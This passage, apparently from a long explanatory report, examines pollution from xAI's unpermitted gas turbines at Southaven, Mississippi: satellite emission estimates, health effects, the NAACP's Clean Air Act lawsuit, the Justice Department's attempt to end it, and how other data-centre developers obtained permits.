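| Southaven, 41 with a permit | 1,200 MW | 423 | 0.35 |

### How many turbines make a major source?

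At 3.5 tons per megawatt, about 71 megawatts of turbines would reach the 250-ton threshold. That is a seventh of the capacity xAI had in Southaven by January 2026.

Emissions varied widely around that average, because 14 of the 27 turbines were SMT-130s with SCR and the other 13 were larger models without it. The engineer's two estimates give a better figure for a turbine without SCR. Adding six of them raised the plant's potential emissions by 775 tons, or about 129 tons each, so two would be enough to make a plant a major source.

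SCR cuts potential emissions by roughly a factor of ten. The NAACP's complaint gives the permanent plant's limit as 423 tons for 1,200 megawatts. At that rate, a plant would reach 250 tons at about 710 megawatts. If the permanent plant emitted as much per megawatt as the first 27 temporary turbines, its potential emissions would be about 4,200 tons.

Some of that difference arises because the permanent plant uses other turbine models. For the SMT-130 alone, the August 2024 estimate for Memphis works out at about 27 tons a year per turbine without SCR, after subtracting the small turbines' emissions at the rate their maker guaranteed. SCHD's permit allows 87 tons for 15 SMT-130s with SCR, or about 6 tons each. That is a reduction of just under 80 percent for a model that was already fairly clean.

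The permanent plant's application listed more than 1,300 tons a year of health-harming pollutants and over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases, Floodlight reported. MZX Tech predicted from its own modelling that the exhaust would exceed "significant impact levels" up to 20 kilometres away. Regulators use those levels to decide whether a plant's effect on the air needs closer study, so exceeding one does not necessarily mean breaching a health standard.

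### How much did the Southaven turbines emit?

The temporary turbines have no continuous NOx monitors, so researchers have had to estimate their emissions from outside. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures NO2 over the United States every hour of daylight. A single image is too noisy to show the plume clearly, so the team rotated the images to line up the wind direction and averaged two weeks of them at a time. They then subtracted the NO2 pattern from before the turbines arrived, which removed most of the city's other pollution from the averaged images.

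The emission rate is the amount of NO2 in each metre of the plume's length multiplied by the wind speed. If a one-metre slice across the plume held 25 grams of NO2 and the wind blew at 4 metres a second (both invented figures), 100 grams would pass every second, or 360 kilograms an hour. NOx also includes nitric oxide, which TEMPO doesn't measure, so the team multiplied the NO2 rate by 1.38 to estimate NOx. In this example, that gives about 500 kilograms an hour.

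The researchers also tried their method on seven power plants that do have continuous monitors, and its results were too low by an average factor of 1.78. To correct for this, they multiplied the Southaven results by 1.78, which would turn the 500 kilograms in the example into almost 900.

The team first detected a plume in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. The rate averaged 870 kilograms an hour, plus or minus 165, from March to mid-August 2026, and reached about 1,250 in August. At the average rate, emissions would total 8,400 US tons over a full year.

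In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated only a quarter of that rate, an average of 216 kilograms an hour from April to July, equivalent to about 2,100 US tons a year. They based this on the list of turbines on site, the emissions expected from each model and data on how much the turbines ran in June.

Both papers are preprints, released before peer review. The slightly different months they cover can't explain such a large gap between their estimates. Part of the gap comes from a correction that Gauld and colleagues based on seven plants in remote places. That correction may not suit a plant on the edge of a city. Without the correction, their average would be 489 kilograms an hour, still more than twice the lower estimate.

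Data on the turbines and their fuel support the lower estimate. Two TM2500s tested at another site emitted 0.36 and 0.38 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour. At that rate, emitting 870 kilograms an hour would require generating about 2,350 megawatts, more than the full capacity of all 69 turbines. Qiang and colleagues also used scheduled gas deliveries to estimate emissions of 181 to 309 kilograms an hour from mid-July to September, which includes Gauld and colleagues' August peak.

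The calculation from gas deliveries also assumes that the turbines in Southaven are as clean as those tested elsewhere. If their water injection works badly, or if they start and stop often, they could emit much more from the same fuel. Testing their exhaust would show whether they do.

Gauld and colleagues' average for the temporary fleet is about 19 times higher than the permit for the permanent plant allows. That permit covers different turbines, so the ratio compares the temporary fleet with the standard the state set for its replacement and doesn't measure a breach. Even on the lower estimate, the fleet emitted at about five times the permanent turbines' combined annual limit.

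### Did the turbines change the air over Southaven?

The turbines almost certainly raised NO2 levels. Qiang and colleagues compared the area within 5 kilometres of the turbines with similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away. They matched each TEMPO scan from 2026 with scans from the same hour and day in the previous two years to account for ordinary seasonal changes. From April to July, the difference between the two areas grew by the equivalent of about 49 percent of the earlier NO2 level near the turbines. In August and September, the increase was more than twice as large.

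TROPOMI, an instrument on a different satellite, also recorded the rise. The researchers used its data to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations in the United States. Southaven's change was the most unusual at any of the locations in any year since 2020.

The study also found evidence that makes a source other than the turbines very unlikely. The increase grew as xAI added turbines without SCR, and it extended downwind. Two nearby TVA gas plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. The researchers found no increase during construction at the site before the turbines arrived, or at a large data centre under construction in Louisiana.

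Satellites measure the total NO2 in the lower atmosphere above a patch of ground, so the studies don't show how much people breathed at street level and can't establish whether the air broke the federal standard. A ground monitor could, but the nearest two that had recently been active are 25 and 28 kilometres away, both outside the area with the clearest rise. Federal records that run to May contain no 2026 data from the closer one.

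MDEQ told Floodlight that "applicable air quality standards still apply" to the turbines even though they have no permits. Without a monitor nearby, the agency would have trouble telling whether NO2 exceeded those standards.

### What did the studies in Memphis find?

After criticism of the turbines at Colossus 1, the city of Memphis hired contractors to test the air for pollutants including NO2 and formaldehyde on 13 and 16 June 2025. In its news release, the city called the results both "only a snapshot in time" and "definitive and reassuring", according to MLK50, a Memphis news site. A critic objected to the wind conditions during the tests.

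The city's first description is the better one. Samples from two days can rule out very high pollution at those places and times, but they can't measure an average over months. A sampler upwind of the turbines will also miss their exhaust. The site's new substation had come online in May, so xAI may have been running fewer turbines than in the winter.

*We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), a TIME investigation, published a satellite analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that compared NO2 levels in South Memphis before and after June 2024, when the first turbines were arriving. The average rose by 3 percent, but peak levels rose by 79 percent immediately around the data centre and, according to Blavity's account of the findings, by 9 percent in Boxtown.

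The 79 percent figure describes the highest readings close to the site, which a few days of still air can push up. It doesn't measure the change in what residents breathe every day. A comparison of two periods also reflects any changes in weather, traffic and other industry. The analysis is consistent with pollution from the turbines but, unlike the later work in Southaven, doesn't isolate their effect.

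*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, by Jia, Titu and Batbaatar of the University of Memphis, found that the air became only slightly worse. According to The Mainstream (2025), the researchers combined satellite data, ground measurements and xAI's emissions reports because there are no permanent monitors near the site. They studied Boxtown, 2.5 miles east of the data centre, and Riverview, 6.8 miles to the northeast. PM2.5 rose by about 1 percent, while sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and NO2 stayed below national standards.

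That result depends heavily on the company's figures. The Daily Memphian reported Jia's earlier modelling under the headline *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are accurate*. If xAI's reports left out turbines or understated their emissions, the model would understate the pollution too.

The two universities' findings can both be right. A source can cause high NO2 readings nearby on some days but still have little effect on average PM2.5 a few miles away, because much of the PM2.5 from NOx forms later and farther downwind.

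Opponents also question whether meeting national standards is enough. The NAACP cites a federal court's finding that PM2.5 has no safe level and that any increase adds some risk. By that reasoning, even a 1 percent rise does a small amount of harm. In southwest Memphis, the rise adds to PM2.5 levels that were already at or near the federal limit.

### Who lives near the turbines?

About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found the clearest rise in NO2 from the Southaven plant. About 30,000 are children and 18,000 are 65 or older. Two-thirds of the residents live in Tennessee, but Mississippi decided whether the turbines needed permits. Seventy-six percent of the residents are Black (93 percent on the Tennessee side), and 27 percent live below the federal poverty line.

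The population near the plant differs from that of the surrounding counties. Reuters examined the area within five miles of the turbines and compared each side of the state line with its own county:

| Side of the state line | Black residents within five miles | Black residents in the county |
|---|---|---|
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | 46% | 33% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 94% | 52% |

Many residents also have health problems that air pollution can aggravate. The estimated asthma rate is above the county's in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles. The rate of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes breathing difficult, is above the county's in 24. People nearby are therefore more vulnerable than average, but these rates are not evidence that the turbines caused the illnesses.

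The Memphis area had a smog problem before xAI arrived. According to Memphis Community Against Pollution, ozone in Memphis exceeded the federal limit in 2021, 2022 and 2023, including on almost 20 days in June 2023. The NAACP reports that high-ozone days in DeSoto County have become more frequent since 2019. In 2026, the American Lung Association gave both DeSoto and Shelby counties an F for ozone.

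No one knows how much the turbines have added to the smog. NOx in fresh exhaust can briefly destroy ozone near the source, then help form more downwind in sunlight. Estimating one plant's share therefore requires a model of the region's atmospheric chemistry. Qiang and colleagues left ozone out of their estimate of deaths, and the air studies in Memphis looked mainly at other pollutants.

### How much harm did the pollution do?

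Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, a loss they value at $49 million. Their model simulates how the NOx spreads and partly turns into fine nitrate particles. It then calculates how much additional PM2.5 people breathe in each place, and estimates deaths using the rise in death rates that long-term health studies have linked to such exposure.

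A second air model gives 6.0 deaths, and using a more recent health study with the first model gives 8.5. The emission rate affects the estimate even more. If deaths increase in proportion to emissions, as they roughly do in such models, Gauld and colleagues' higher rate would imply about 18 deaths a year.

Even with the lower emission rate, 4.4 is probably too low as a total. It leaves out the particles the turbines emit directly, any ozone their emissions help form, and the effects of breathing NO2 itself, such as childhood asthma. The NAACP's estimate of 236 tons of PM2.5 a year from just 33 turbines suggests that leaving out the direct particles matters.

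Only about half of the estimated deaths are within 150 kilometres of the plant, because nitrate particles take hours to form. Mississippi accounts for 18 percent of the deaths, Tennessee for 35 percent and the rest of the country for 47 percent. People near the turbines have the largest increase in NO2, but many more people farther away breathe small amounts of the particles.

In the study's calculations, turbines without SCR produced about 78 percent of the plant's electricity and about 98 percent of its NOx, so nearly all the estimated harm comes from them. Over 30 years, fitting SCR to new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost. The benefits would not cover the cost during a temporary stay at one site, or if a state counted only the harm within its borders. Mississippi based its exemption on each turbine's stay at one site, which made the benefits of SCR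 appear smaller than they would be over the turbine's life.

In February, before the state issued its permit, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) released a study that predicted tens of millions of dollars in health damage from the Southaven plant. The study examined the 41 permanent turbines xAI was proposing, so its total doesn't apply to the temporary ones.

Residents have described other harm. Krystal Polk, who has asthma, told Floodlight that she had emptied her family's home across the street from the plant and given up her plan to retire there. According to the NAACP's court filings, a nurse who lived less than a mile away wore earplugs at night because of the noise and later moved. Other NAACP members spend less time outdoors or invite relatives less often. These accounts are direct evidence that residents were disturbed and changed how they live, but they don't establish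 that the exhaust made anyone ill.

None of the air studies tracked residents' health or counted hospital visits. A study that did could check whether asthma attacks near the plant increase on days when the wind carries the exhaust towards homes. Confirming the estimate of deaths would be much harder, because four or even 18 more a year, spread across many states, would be too few to distinguish from the normal variation in death rates.

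## Could a court stop the turbines once they were running?

A federal judge can order xAI to shut down the Southaven turbines while the lawsuit over their permits continues. The NAACP asked for such an order, called a preliminary injunction, on 6 May 2026. Judge Brown had not ruled on the request when she let the case go ahead on 30 October, and Earthjustice's case page listed no ruling in late November. She had spent the autumn deciding whether the NAACP could bring the case at all, a question that both xAI and the Justice Department had raised.

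### How a citizen suit works

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue a polluter for breaking an emission limit or for lacking a required permit. If they win, the court can order the polluter to comply, fine it for each day of violation, or both. The fine goes to the US Treasury, not the plaintiffs, although a judge can direct up to $100,000 of it to projects that benefit public health or the environment.

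Congress gave public authorities several ways to step in. Before suing over emission standards or limits, the plaintiffs must give the EPA, the state and the alleged violator 60 days' notice. If the EPA or the state files its own lawsuit and is "diligently prosecuting" it, the citizen suit can't go ahead. The federal government can also join a citizen suit at any stage.

The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued on 14 April, the sixtieth day. In the meantime, neither the EPA nor Mississippi had taken xAI to court, and Mississippi had issued the permit for the permanent plant. The state's July settlement with MZX Tech came too late to block the suit in this way, and was an administrative order rather than a court case.

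Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which means they must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a favourable ruling would help to remedy. An organisation can rely on injuries to its members if the case fits its purpose and the members don't have to take part individually. The NAACP has more than 140 members in DeSoto County and more than 2,500 in Shelby County, according to its complaint. Besides the nurse who lived less than a mile from the plant, the complaint describes a couple five and a half miles away, one of whom has been hospitalised with breathing problems, and a retired man about five miles away who spends most of his time outdoors.

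None of these members has to prove that the turbines made them ill. In its injunction brief, the NAACP cited an appeals court decision that people harmed by air pollution can sue a company that emits the same pollutant nearby. It also cited MZX Tech's own forecasts that the cleaner permanent plant would have a significant effect on air quality in an area that includes the members' homes.

xAI argued that the NAACP couldn't sue on its members' behalf. Brown rejected this on 30 October, finding that the Act gave the plaintiffs standing. The Mississippi Free Press's *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit* attributes a standing argument to the Justice Department too, but the department's main claim was different. It argued that the government could end the case whether or not the NAACP's members had suffered an injury.

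### What happened after the NAACP sued?

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 February | The NAACP sends its notice |
| 14 April | The NAACP sues xAI and MZX Tech |
| 6 May | The NAACP asks for a preliminary injunction |
| 15 June | The Justice Department asks to join the case and dismiss it |
| 24 August | Date set for a hearing of evidence on the injunction |
| 18 September | The Justice Department appeals, although Brown has not ruled |
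| 19 October | Brown lets the government join but refuses to dismiss the case |
| 30 October | Brown refuses xAI's own request to dismiss it |
| 30 November | Law360 reports that the government has asked for permission to appeal |

By 13 May, the government had told the court that it was considering whether to get involved. The court then gave xAI until 15 June to respond to the injunction request and file any motion to dismiss, and gave the government the same deadline. The NAACP asked the court to strike the government's filing. The government replied in July that the request fell far short of the standard for striking a filing, according to MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026).

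A lawsuit doesn't oblige the defendant to stop, and xAI kept adding turbines. The fleet grew from 37 when the NAACP sued to 69 by mid-July, before xAI's settlement with the state barred any more. By then, the state had done more than the court to limit the fleet.

Because the settlement also removes the temporary turbines in stages until July 2027, every month without a decision reduces what an injunction could achieve.

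xAI might also argue that the removals leave the court with nothing to decide. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, threw out a citizen suit against the city of Dallas because the EPA had obtained compliance after the plaintiffs sued. The NAACP could reply that removing the turbines doesn't settle whether xAI should pay for the days on which it ran them without permits.

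### Can the government end a private lawsuit?

The Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff, formally on the NAACP's side, and then to end it. Under federal court rules, a plaintiff can drop a case without the judge's agreement until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment. xAI had done neither, so the government claimed an "absolute right" to dismiss the whole lawsuit, including the NAACP's claims. It asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would have stopped the NAACP from bringing the same claims again.

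The UnPopulist's *The DOJ Claims the Power to Kill Environmental Lawsuits by Private Citizens* reports that the federal government had never entered a citizen suit against a private company to end it. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, also calls the DOJ's argument novel and notes that it could extend to other statutes.

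The Justice Department argued in part that Congress had made the EPA and the states the main enforcers of the Act and given private parties only a supporting role. It relied on *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision about a similar water pollution law. In that decision, the Court described a hypothetical case in which the EPA ordered a polluter to comply and, in return, agreed not to seek fines. The Court reasoned that a private suit for those fines would interfere with the agreement. The department argued that a decision to take no enforcement action at all deserved the same respect.

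But in the Court's example, the EPA had ordered the polluter to comply. In Southaven, neither government had asked xAI to get permits for the temporary turbines. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program found that courts had limited citizen suits "at the margins" in the cases the government cited, and that no court had adopted the government's central argument.

The Clean Air Act already lets the government block a citizen suit by bringing and diligently prosecuting its own case, which is also awkward for the government's position. If it could end any citizen suit by joining and objecting, it would never need to bring its own case to block one. The Harvard programme noted that the government's brief left this problem largely unexplained. The Clean Air Act also has no clause like the one in the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue over fraud against the government but expressly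 allows the government to dismiss their suits.

The government based its answer to both points on the Constitution. Article II gives the executive power to the President, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The government argued that this includes deciding which violations to leave alone, and that if it could stop a citizen suit only by prosecuting xAI, Congress would in effect be forcing the President to prosecute. It asked Brown to avoid the constitutional problem by reading a right of dismissal into the Act.

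The Justice Department accepted that Congress can let people sue over their own losses, as workers do under civil rights law. It objected to private parties seeking fines that go to the Treasury and compensate nobody. Justice Antonin Scalia had written in a dissent in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that such a power turned an environmental group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA". The majority held that fines can help plaintiffs even if the Treasury keeps the money, because they deter the polluter from doing the same thing again. The department acknowledged that this decision bound Brown but reserved the right to challenge it on appeal.

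Brown rejected the argument on 19 October. She wrote that there was "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that let the government end a citizen suit on its own, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. She also did not share the government's "serious constitutional doubts". She found that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

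xAI had gone further than the government, arguing that citizen suits under the Act are unconstitutional in themselves. Other companies had tried this argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two of their cases in 2025, Mississippi Today reported. In her 30 October opinion, which also rejected the claim that the turbines were mobile sources, Brown wrote that citizen-suit plaintiffs "sue on their own behalf, in their own name". The penalties they seek redress harm to themselves, she reasoned, so they are not using the President's power. She also rejected an argument based on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties.

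Brown's reasoning depends on treating a fine as a remedy for the plaintiffs, which *Laidlaw* allows. It is easier to argue that an injunction is such a remedy, because shutting down the turbines would directly change the air that NAACP members breathe. The government tried to avoid the distinction between fines and injunctions by arguing that a right to dismiss the suit would cover the whole suit, whatever remedy the plaintiffs sought.

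Steve Vladeck, a legal scholar, objected that the government was claiming the power to stop the case without arguing that xAI was acting legally. The UnPopulist, which quotes him, notes that he sits on the board of Earthjustice. Meyer (2026), the litigation director at the Southern Environmental Law Center, wrote that the department "does not dispute" that the turbines lack permits. But the government didn't concede a violation, and referred to violations only on the assumption that "any occurred".

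### Could an appeal change the outcome?

The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit on 18 September, before Brown had ruled, calling her delay an "effective denial". IBTimes UK reported that the appeals court refused to pause the case because she hadn't yet ruled. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DOJ Says US Can Ax NAACP Suit Over X.AI Pollution* that after she ruled against the government, it kept arguing that it could dismiss the suit. Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the government asked for permission to appeal her ruling at the end of November.

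It needed permission because a party usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal. Judges can make an exception for a legal question that could decide the whole case. An early appeal would not necessarily halt the case in Brown's court, but it would give xAI and the government another reason to ask for a pause.

The Fifth Circuit may be more receptive than Brown. In a 2024 citizen suit against ExxonMobil under the Clean Air Act, eight of its judges worried that such suits could take over the executive's role in deciding whom to prosecute. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, but one of their three reasons was that the federal government supported that suit, whereas it opposes the one against xAI.

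A final victory for the NAACP on this point would confirm that a company can face a private lawsuit even if its regulator said it needed no permit, as Greenberg Traurig observed before the ruling. It would not establish that xAI broke the law. A victory for the government would make a regulator's decision not to enforce the law much more valuable to a company, because that decision could stop others from enforcing it too.

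### What did the Pentagon tell the court?

The government supported its motion with a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. He called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok is one of four proprietary state-of-the-art models that can support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. The military uses a version called the Grok Gov Model.

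Stanley cited Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran, as an example. He said Grok, working through a targeting and intelligence system called Maven, had enabled US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He warned that many of the military's tools would suffer if a shortage of electricity or computing capacity prevented it from deploying and upgrading the model.

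The declaration is good evidence that the military uses Grok and wants to keep using it, but the passages quoted in the government's brief don't show how much of that use depends on turbines without permits. If xAI lost some of its electricity, it might keep the military's model running by renting less capacity to other companies, if its contracts allow it. Stanley's point about upgrades is stronger, because training a new version of Grok can require a large part of a cluster.

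Governor Tate Reeves provided a letter on Mississippi's behalf. The state argued that shutting down the turbines would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy" and upset the balance between state and federal authority under the Clean Air Act. Hardiman reported in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* that the state also saw the lawsuit as a threat to its ability to regulate its own environment. The letter gave the Justice Department a second argument, that both governments responsible for enforcing the Act in Southaven opposed the suit.

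Brown wrote that she did "not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The government had itself argued that its reasons did "not dictate whether this Court should dismiss" the case and that courts should not review them. By that argument, whether the government had an absolute right to end the suit did not depend on how good its reasons were.

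### Where could national security still matter?

It could matter a great deal to the injunction. To get one, the NAACP must show four things:

- It is likely to win the case.
- Its members are likely to suffer irreparable harm if the turbines keep running in the meantime.
- The harm to them outweighs the harm an injunction would do to xAI.
- An injunction would be in the public interest.

The October rulings help the NAACP show that it is likely to win, because Brown has already rejected xAI's main defence. To show irreparable harm, the NAACP relies on the health risks of additional pollution and the disruption to its members' lives. National security would come up when the judge weighs how an injunction would affect both sides and the public.

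The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the navy's use of sonar in training off California. Environmental groups had won restrictions to protect marine mammals. The Court lifted those the navy had challenged, giving considerable weight to senior officers' evidence about military readiness. xAI and the government can use that decision to argue that Brown should defer to Stanley. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the navy was defending its own exercises, while here the military is one customer of a private company that also sells computing to others.

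The NAACP argued in its brief that Congress had already defined the public interest when it passed the Clean Air Act, and that a judge must weigh the consequences with that in mind. It called the permit system "a safety belt" rather than red tape.

Brown could also order something short of closing the whole plant. She could give xAI time to move work elsewhere, or stop only the turbines without SCR, which Qiang and colleagues estimate produce nearly all of the plant's NOx. Stopping those turbines would still be a serious loss for xAI, because they also supply most of the plant's electricity. A smaller order might limit operations on high-ozone days.

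The NAACP also wants the court to require the best available pollution controls when the case ends, but most or all of the temporary turbines may be gone by then.

### How large could the penalty be?

The NAACP asks for up to $124,426 for each day of violation. If Brown counted one violation a day from 1 August 2025, when the first turbines were on site, until her ruling on 30 October 2026, the maximum would be:

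455 days × $124,426 = $56.6 million

That is less than 0.3 percent of the $20 billion xAI has said it is investing in Southaven, and less than two days of Google's rent, which is about $30 million a day.

The total could be much higher if the court counted violations differently. The NAACP alleges breaches of Mississippi's permit requirements, the PSD programme for major sources, and the federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A separate penalty for each set of rules would triple the maximum. Counting each turbine separately would multiply it by about 36.

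| Method of counting | Penalty days | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation a day | 455 | $56.6 million | 0.28% |
| One a day for each set of rules | 1,365 | $170 million | 0.85% |
| One a day for each turbine | About 16,450 | $2.05 billion | About 10% |

The last row is an estimate from the turbine counts in the state's list. It starts with three turbines on 1 August 2025 and adds the others only at the next date with an available total, so it is slightly low. It also assumes that the first 11 turbines due for removal stopped on 18 August 2026. With all 69 on site, the maximum would have been about $8.6 million a day, still under a third of Google's rent.

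Counting each turbine as a separate violation would be hard to reconcile with part of the NAACP's case. A single turbine would probably fall below the PSD threshold, so the NAACP has to add the turbines together to show that xAI needed a PSD permit. xAI could reply that running one plant without that permit is one violation. Counting by turbine fits Mississippi's construction permit requirement better, because that requirement has no minimum size. A court would still have to decide whether each turbine is a separate source.

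All these figures are maximums. MDEQ's letter could lower the amount, but a judge also has to consider how serious the violations were and how much the company gained from them. That gain could be large, since xAI had Colossus 2 running months before it had a permit for any turbine in Southaven. If the final penalty is close to the one-violation figure, another developer in xAI's position could treat it as a minor cost of starting early.

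An injunction would be harder to treat that way, because it could leave the computers without enough power. It would also help the plant's neighbours more than a penalty, since they would receive none of the money. Some Southaven residents have separately filed a proposed class action against xAI and SpaceX over noise. They claim the plant has reduced their quality of life and the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

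## Have other developers built the same way, and have the rules changed?

Many developers now burn gas at their data centres to avoid waiting for the grid, but xAI is unusual in having run so many turbines without any air permit. Meta got state approval before it started building its gas plants in Ohio. The developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, also had permits, although former regulators say they were the wrong kind. Since 2025 the federal government has mostly tried to let developers build sooner, but Texas paused new grid connections for data centres in August 2026.

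### How much gas power do developers plan to build?

Texas has more than 80 gigawatts of new gas plants in development, and about half of that capacity is for data centres. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* cites the count from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects. The data centres' share is more than 20 times the capacity of xAI's temporary turbines in Southaven at their peak. Some of these plants may never open, because developers still have to find customers, money and scarce turbines.

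Data centres across the country plan to use gas for roughly 75 percent of the power they generate themselves, according to a Cleanview estimate reported by Floodlight. Cleanview found that announcements for nearly every project it reviewed also mentioned renewables, hydrogen or nuclear power, but that the renewables were not due until 2028 or later.

The best-documented projects fall into three groups.

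| Route | Project | On-site gas power | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | Meta's Socrates plants, New Albany, Ohio | 400 MW | State siting approval in June and September 2025, before construction |
| Approval first | GW Ranch, Pecos County, Texas | Up to 7,650 MW planned | State air permit before construction |
| Approval first | Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas | 5,000 to 6,000 MW planned | State air permit before construction of the power plant |
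| Fast or general permit | Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 360 MW | Minor state air permits in 2024, before the turbines ran |
| No air permit | xAI's temporary turbines, Southaven, Mississippi | 1,776 MW at their peak | A letter from the state exempting them |

### Who got approval first?

Meta's two Socrates power plants supply a data centre outside Columbus and have no connection to the grid. Williams, a pipeline company, is building and running them under a ten-year agreement. According to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, Meta applied for the first plant in early 2025, the Ohio Power Siting Board approved it on 9 June, and construction began that month. The second plant followed in September. Both were due to enter service in the third quarter of 2026.

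The equipment is similar to xAI's. Each plant has 15 gas turbines, 15 piston engines and a bank of batteries. Each also has space for one SMT-130, the trailer-mounted turbine model that xAI used in Memphis and Southaven, but Meta plans to use it only for outages.

The Ohio Power Siting Board decides whether and how a company may build a power plant. It attached 30 conditions to its approval of the second plant, according to its *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant*. That approval is not an air permit. Cleanview's timeline gives no dates for air permits, so it shows only that Meta had the state's consent before construction.

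Ohio has since approved two more gas plants for Meta. The board approved a 250-megawatt plant in New Albany in June 2026, with 36 conditions, the American Public Power Association reported. The other, in Bowling Green, is to reach 350 megawatts by October 2027, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Will-Power 3rd OH Facebook Gas-Fired Plant Begins Const. Any Time*. Together the four plants would have a capacity of one gigawatt.

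Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, praised the second Socrates plant as a way to serve data centres without raising other customers' costs. Three Democratic senators objected on climate and public health grounds to Meta's plans for Ohio and for a site in El Paso, Texas. In a letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), they asked Meta why it had chosen gas, which type of turbine it would use and whether it would capture the carbon dioxide. They didn't accuse Meta of building without permits.

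The two largest projects in Texas are still mostly plans. Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch has a permit to build and operate up to 7.65 gigawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Approves 7.65 GW Air Permit for Pacifico Energy’s AI Power Campus* (2026). Soon afterwards the state approved 93 turbines for Fermi America's Project Matador despite residents' environmental concerns, according to E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth’s massive gas power play*. Fermi needed the permit before it could build the power plant, and Modern Power Systems' *Final clean air permit secured for world’s second largest private power grid* reports that the company still had to complete its financing and tenant negotiations.

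A 5-gigawatt plant can't avoid a full federal review. At the emission rate Mississippi allows for xAI's permanent turbines, it could emit about 1,750 tons of NOx a year, seven times the threshold for a major source.

SpaceX has also obtained a permit in advance for a site in Texas. In November 2026 the state issued an air permit for the company's planned $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its base on the Gulf coast, according to a Politico report cited in Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

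### The small permits at Abilene

Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres across the United States. Its first site, in Abilene, belongs to the developer Crusoe. Land clearing began in June 2024. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, the turbine work ran from December 2024 to January 2026, and the first 200 megawatts of the data centre came online in September 2025. The computers therefore started about four months before the turbines were finished, and probably ran at least partly on grid power.

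Crusoe used two kinds of permit that Texas designed for small or routine sources. A commentary from the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL) compares the state's system to a ladder. The lowest rung is the "permit by rule", which can cover dozens of emergency diesel generators without individual public notice or a hearing. The next rung is the "standard permit" for power plants. The public had its chance to comment in 2007, when Texas wrote the standard permit's conditions, and an operator can now register under it within weeks. The state added a version for gas engines in January 2025.

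These permits covered ten turbines and 62 diesel generators at Abilene. According to Floodlight, they allow more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,000 tons of other harmful pollutants a year. The 1,000 tons is a combined total for several pollutants, so it doesn't mean that any one of them exceeded the 250-ton threshold.

A year later, Crusoe applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)* lists it as a PSD application.

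Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that all the turbines should have been in one application. Under the EPA's "aggregation" policy, regulators treat closely related phases of construction as a single project so that a developer can't divide a major source into several minor ones. In its handbooks, the agency uses the term "sham permit" for a minor permit obtained as the first step of a larger plan.

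Some evidence suggests a larger plan. Cleanview reports that Crusoe ordered ten General Electric turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, although only five went into the first phase. According to promotional material from May 2025, the developers had contracts to secure 1.2 gigawatts by the end of that year. But Crusoe didn't say where all the turbines would go, and a regulator or court would still have to decide whether the phases were one project.

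The purpose of the first ten turbines is also in doubt. Crusoe told Floodlight they would provide only backup power, but Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* quotes an application that describes "primary and backup power". The permits let the turbines run continuously, so the promise to use them only as backup isn't binding, as at Colossus 1.

Crusoe's approach is common in Texas. Floodlight found that at least 38 data centres there had obtained minor permits for on-site power since 2024. The permits cover more than 2,100 diesel generators, which may emit nearly 2,500 tons of NOx a year. More than half of the data centres estimated their emissions just below a level that would have required public input and closer review. One near San Antonio is permitted to emit 99.8 tons, and the threshold is 100. That is lawful if the limit is binding and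 the operator keeps to it, but it leaves almost no room for error.

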